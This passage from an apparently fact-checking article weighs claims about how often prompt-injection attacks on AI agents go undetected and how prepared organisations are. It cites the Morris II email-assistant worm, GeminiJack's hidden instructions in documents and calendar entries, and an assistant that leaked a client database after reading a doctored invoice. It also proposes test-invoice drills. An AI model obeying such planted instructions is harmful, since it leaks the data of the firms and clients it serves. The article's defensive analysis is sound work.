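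Even a well-sourced figure of this kind would be hard to interpret, because undiscovered attacks can't be counted. Suppose 100 attacks succeed and victims discover 60 of them, 40 after more than 72 hours. Two-thirds of the discovered attacks went unnoticed for more than 72 hours, but the share rises to 80% when the 40 undiscovered attacks are included.

There are also few dated attacks from which to calculate any share. The Center's press release cites real-world examples in which attackers stole data, but Help Net Security describes several of the report's examples as proofs of concept. These include Morris II, a worm that spreads through AI email assistants, and GeminiJack, in which instructions hidden in shared documents or calendar entries made Google's enterprise search leak data. Kelly mentions an assistant that forwarded a whole client database after reading a supplier's doctored invoice,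 but gives no company, date or source.

The claim may still be roughly right, but one well-documented case, the Cline injection, can't support a figure of two-thirds. That injection went unnoticed for much longer than 72 hours. Kelly's explanation is plausible, since permitted tool calls look normal in a log and victims therefore learn of an attack from its consequences.

### How prepared organisations are

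VentureBeat surveyed 100 technical decision-makers in late 2025 and found that 34.7% of their organisations had bought and deployed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. The other 65.3% had not or couldn't confirm that they had, so Kelly is wrong to say they all had no specialised defence. Most of those without such tools had no clear plan to buy any.

The survey is small. Because 34.7% of 100 is not a whole number, slightly fewer than 100 people must have answered this question, perhaps 98, with 34 saying yes. Even if the respondents were a random sample of companies, which is unlikely, the true share could be between about 25% and 44%. The question asked about purchases, so a firm that runs a free detector such as Prompt Guard 2, or that strictly limits its agent's tool calls, might truthfully have answered no and still be better protected than one that bought a filter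 and ignores its alarms.

Adoption of generative AI has been fast. Help Net Security cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, in which 82% reported that employees used it in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The survey did not measure the ability to detect an attack.

A firm can measure its own detection time with a monthly drill. Someone outside the accounts department sends in a test invoice with a harmless hidden instruction, such as a request to email an address the firm controls, and records when the agent obeys or refuses, when an alarm goes off and when the person responsible for alarms learns of it. Even if the agent ignores the instruction, a drill that sets off no alarm shows that a tampered invoice can arrive without anyone noticing. The results reflect the firm's own staff, logs and weekend delays, but a year of drills is a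 small sample. If all twelve reach the right person within 72 hours, the true share of slower cases could still be as high as 22%.
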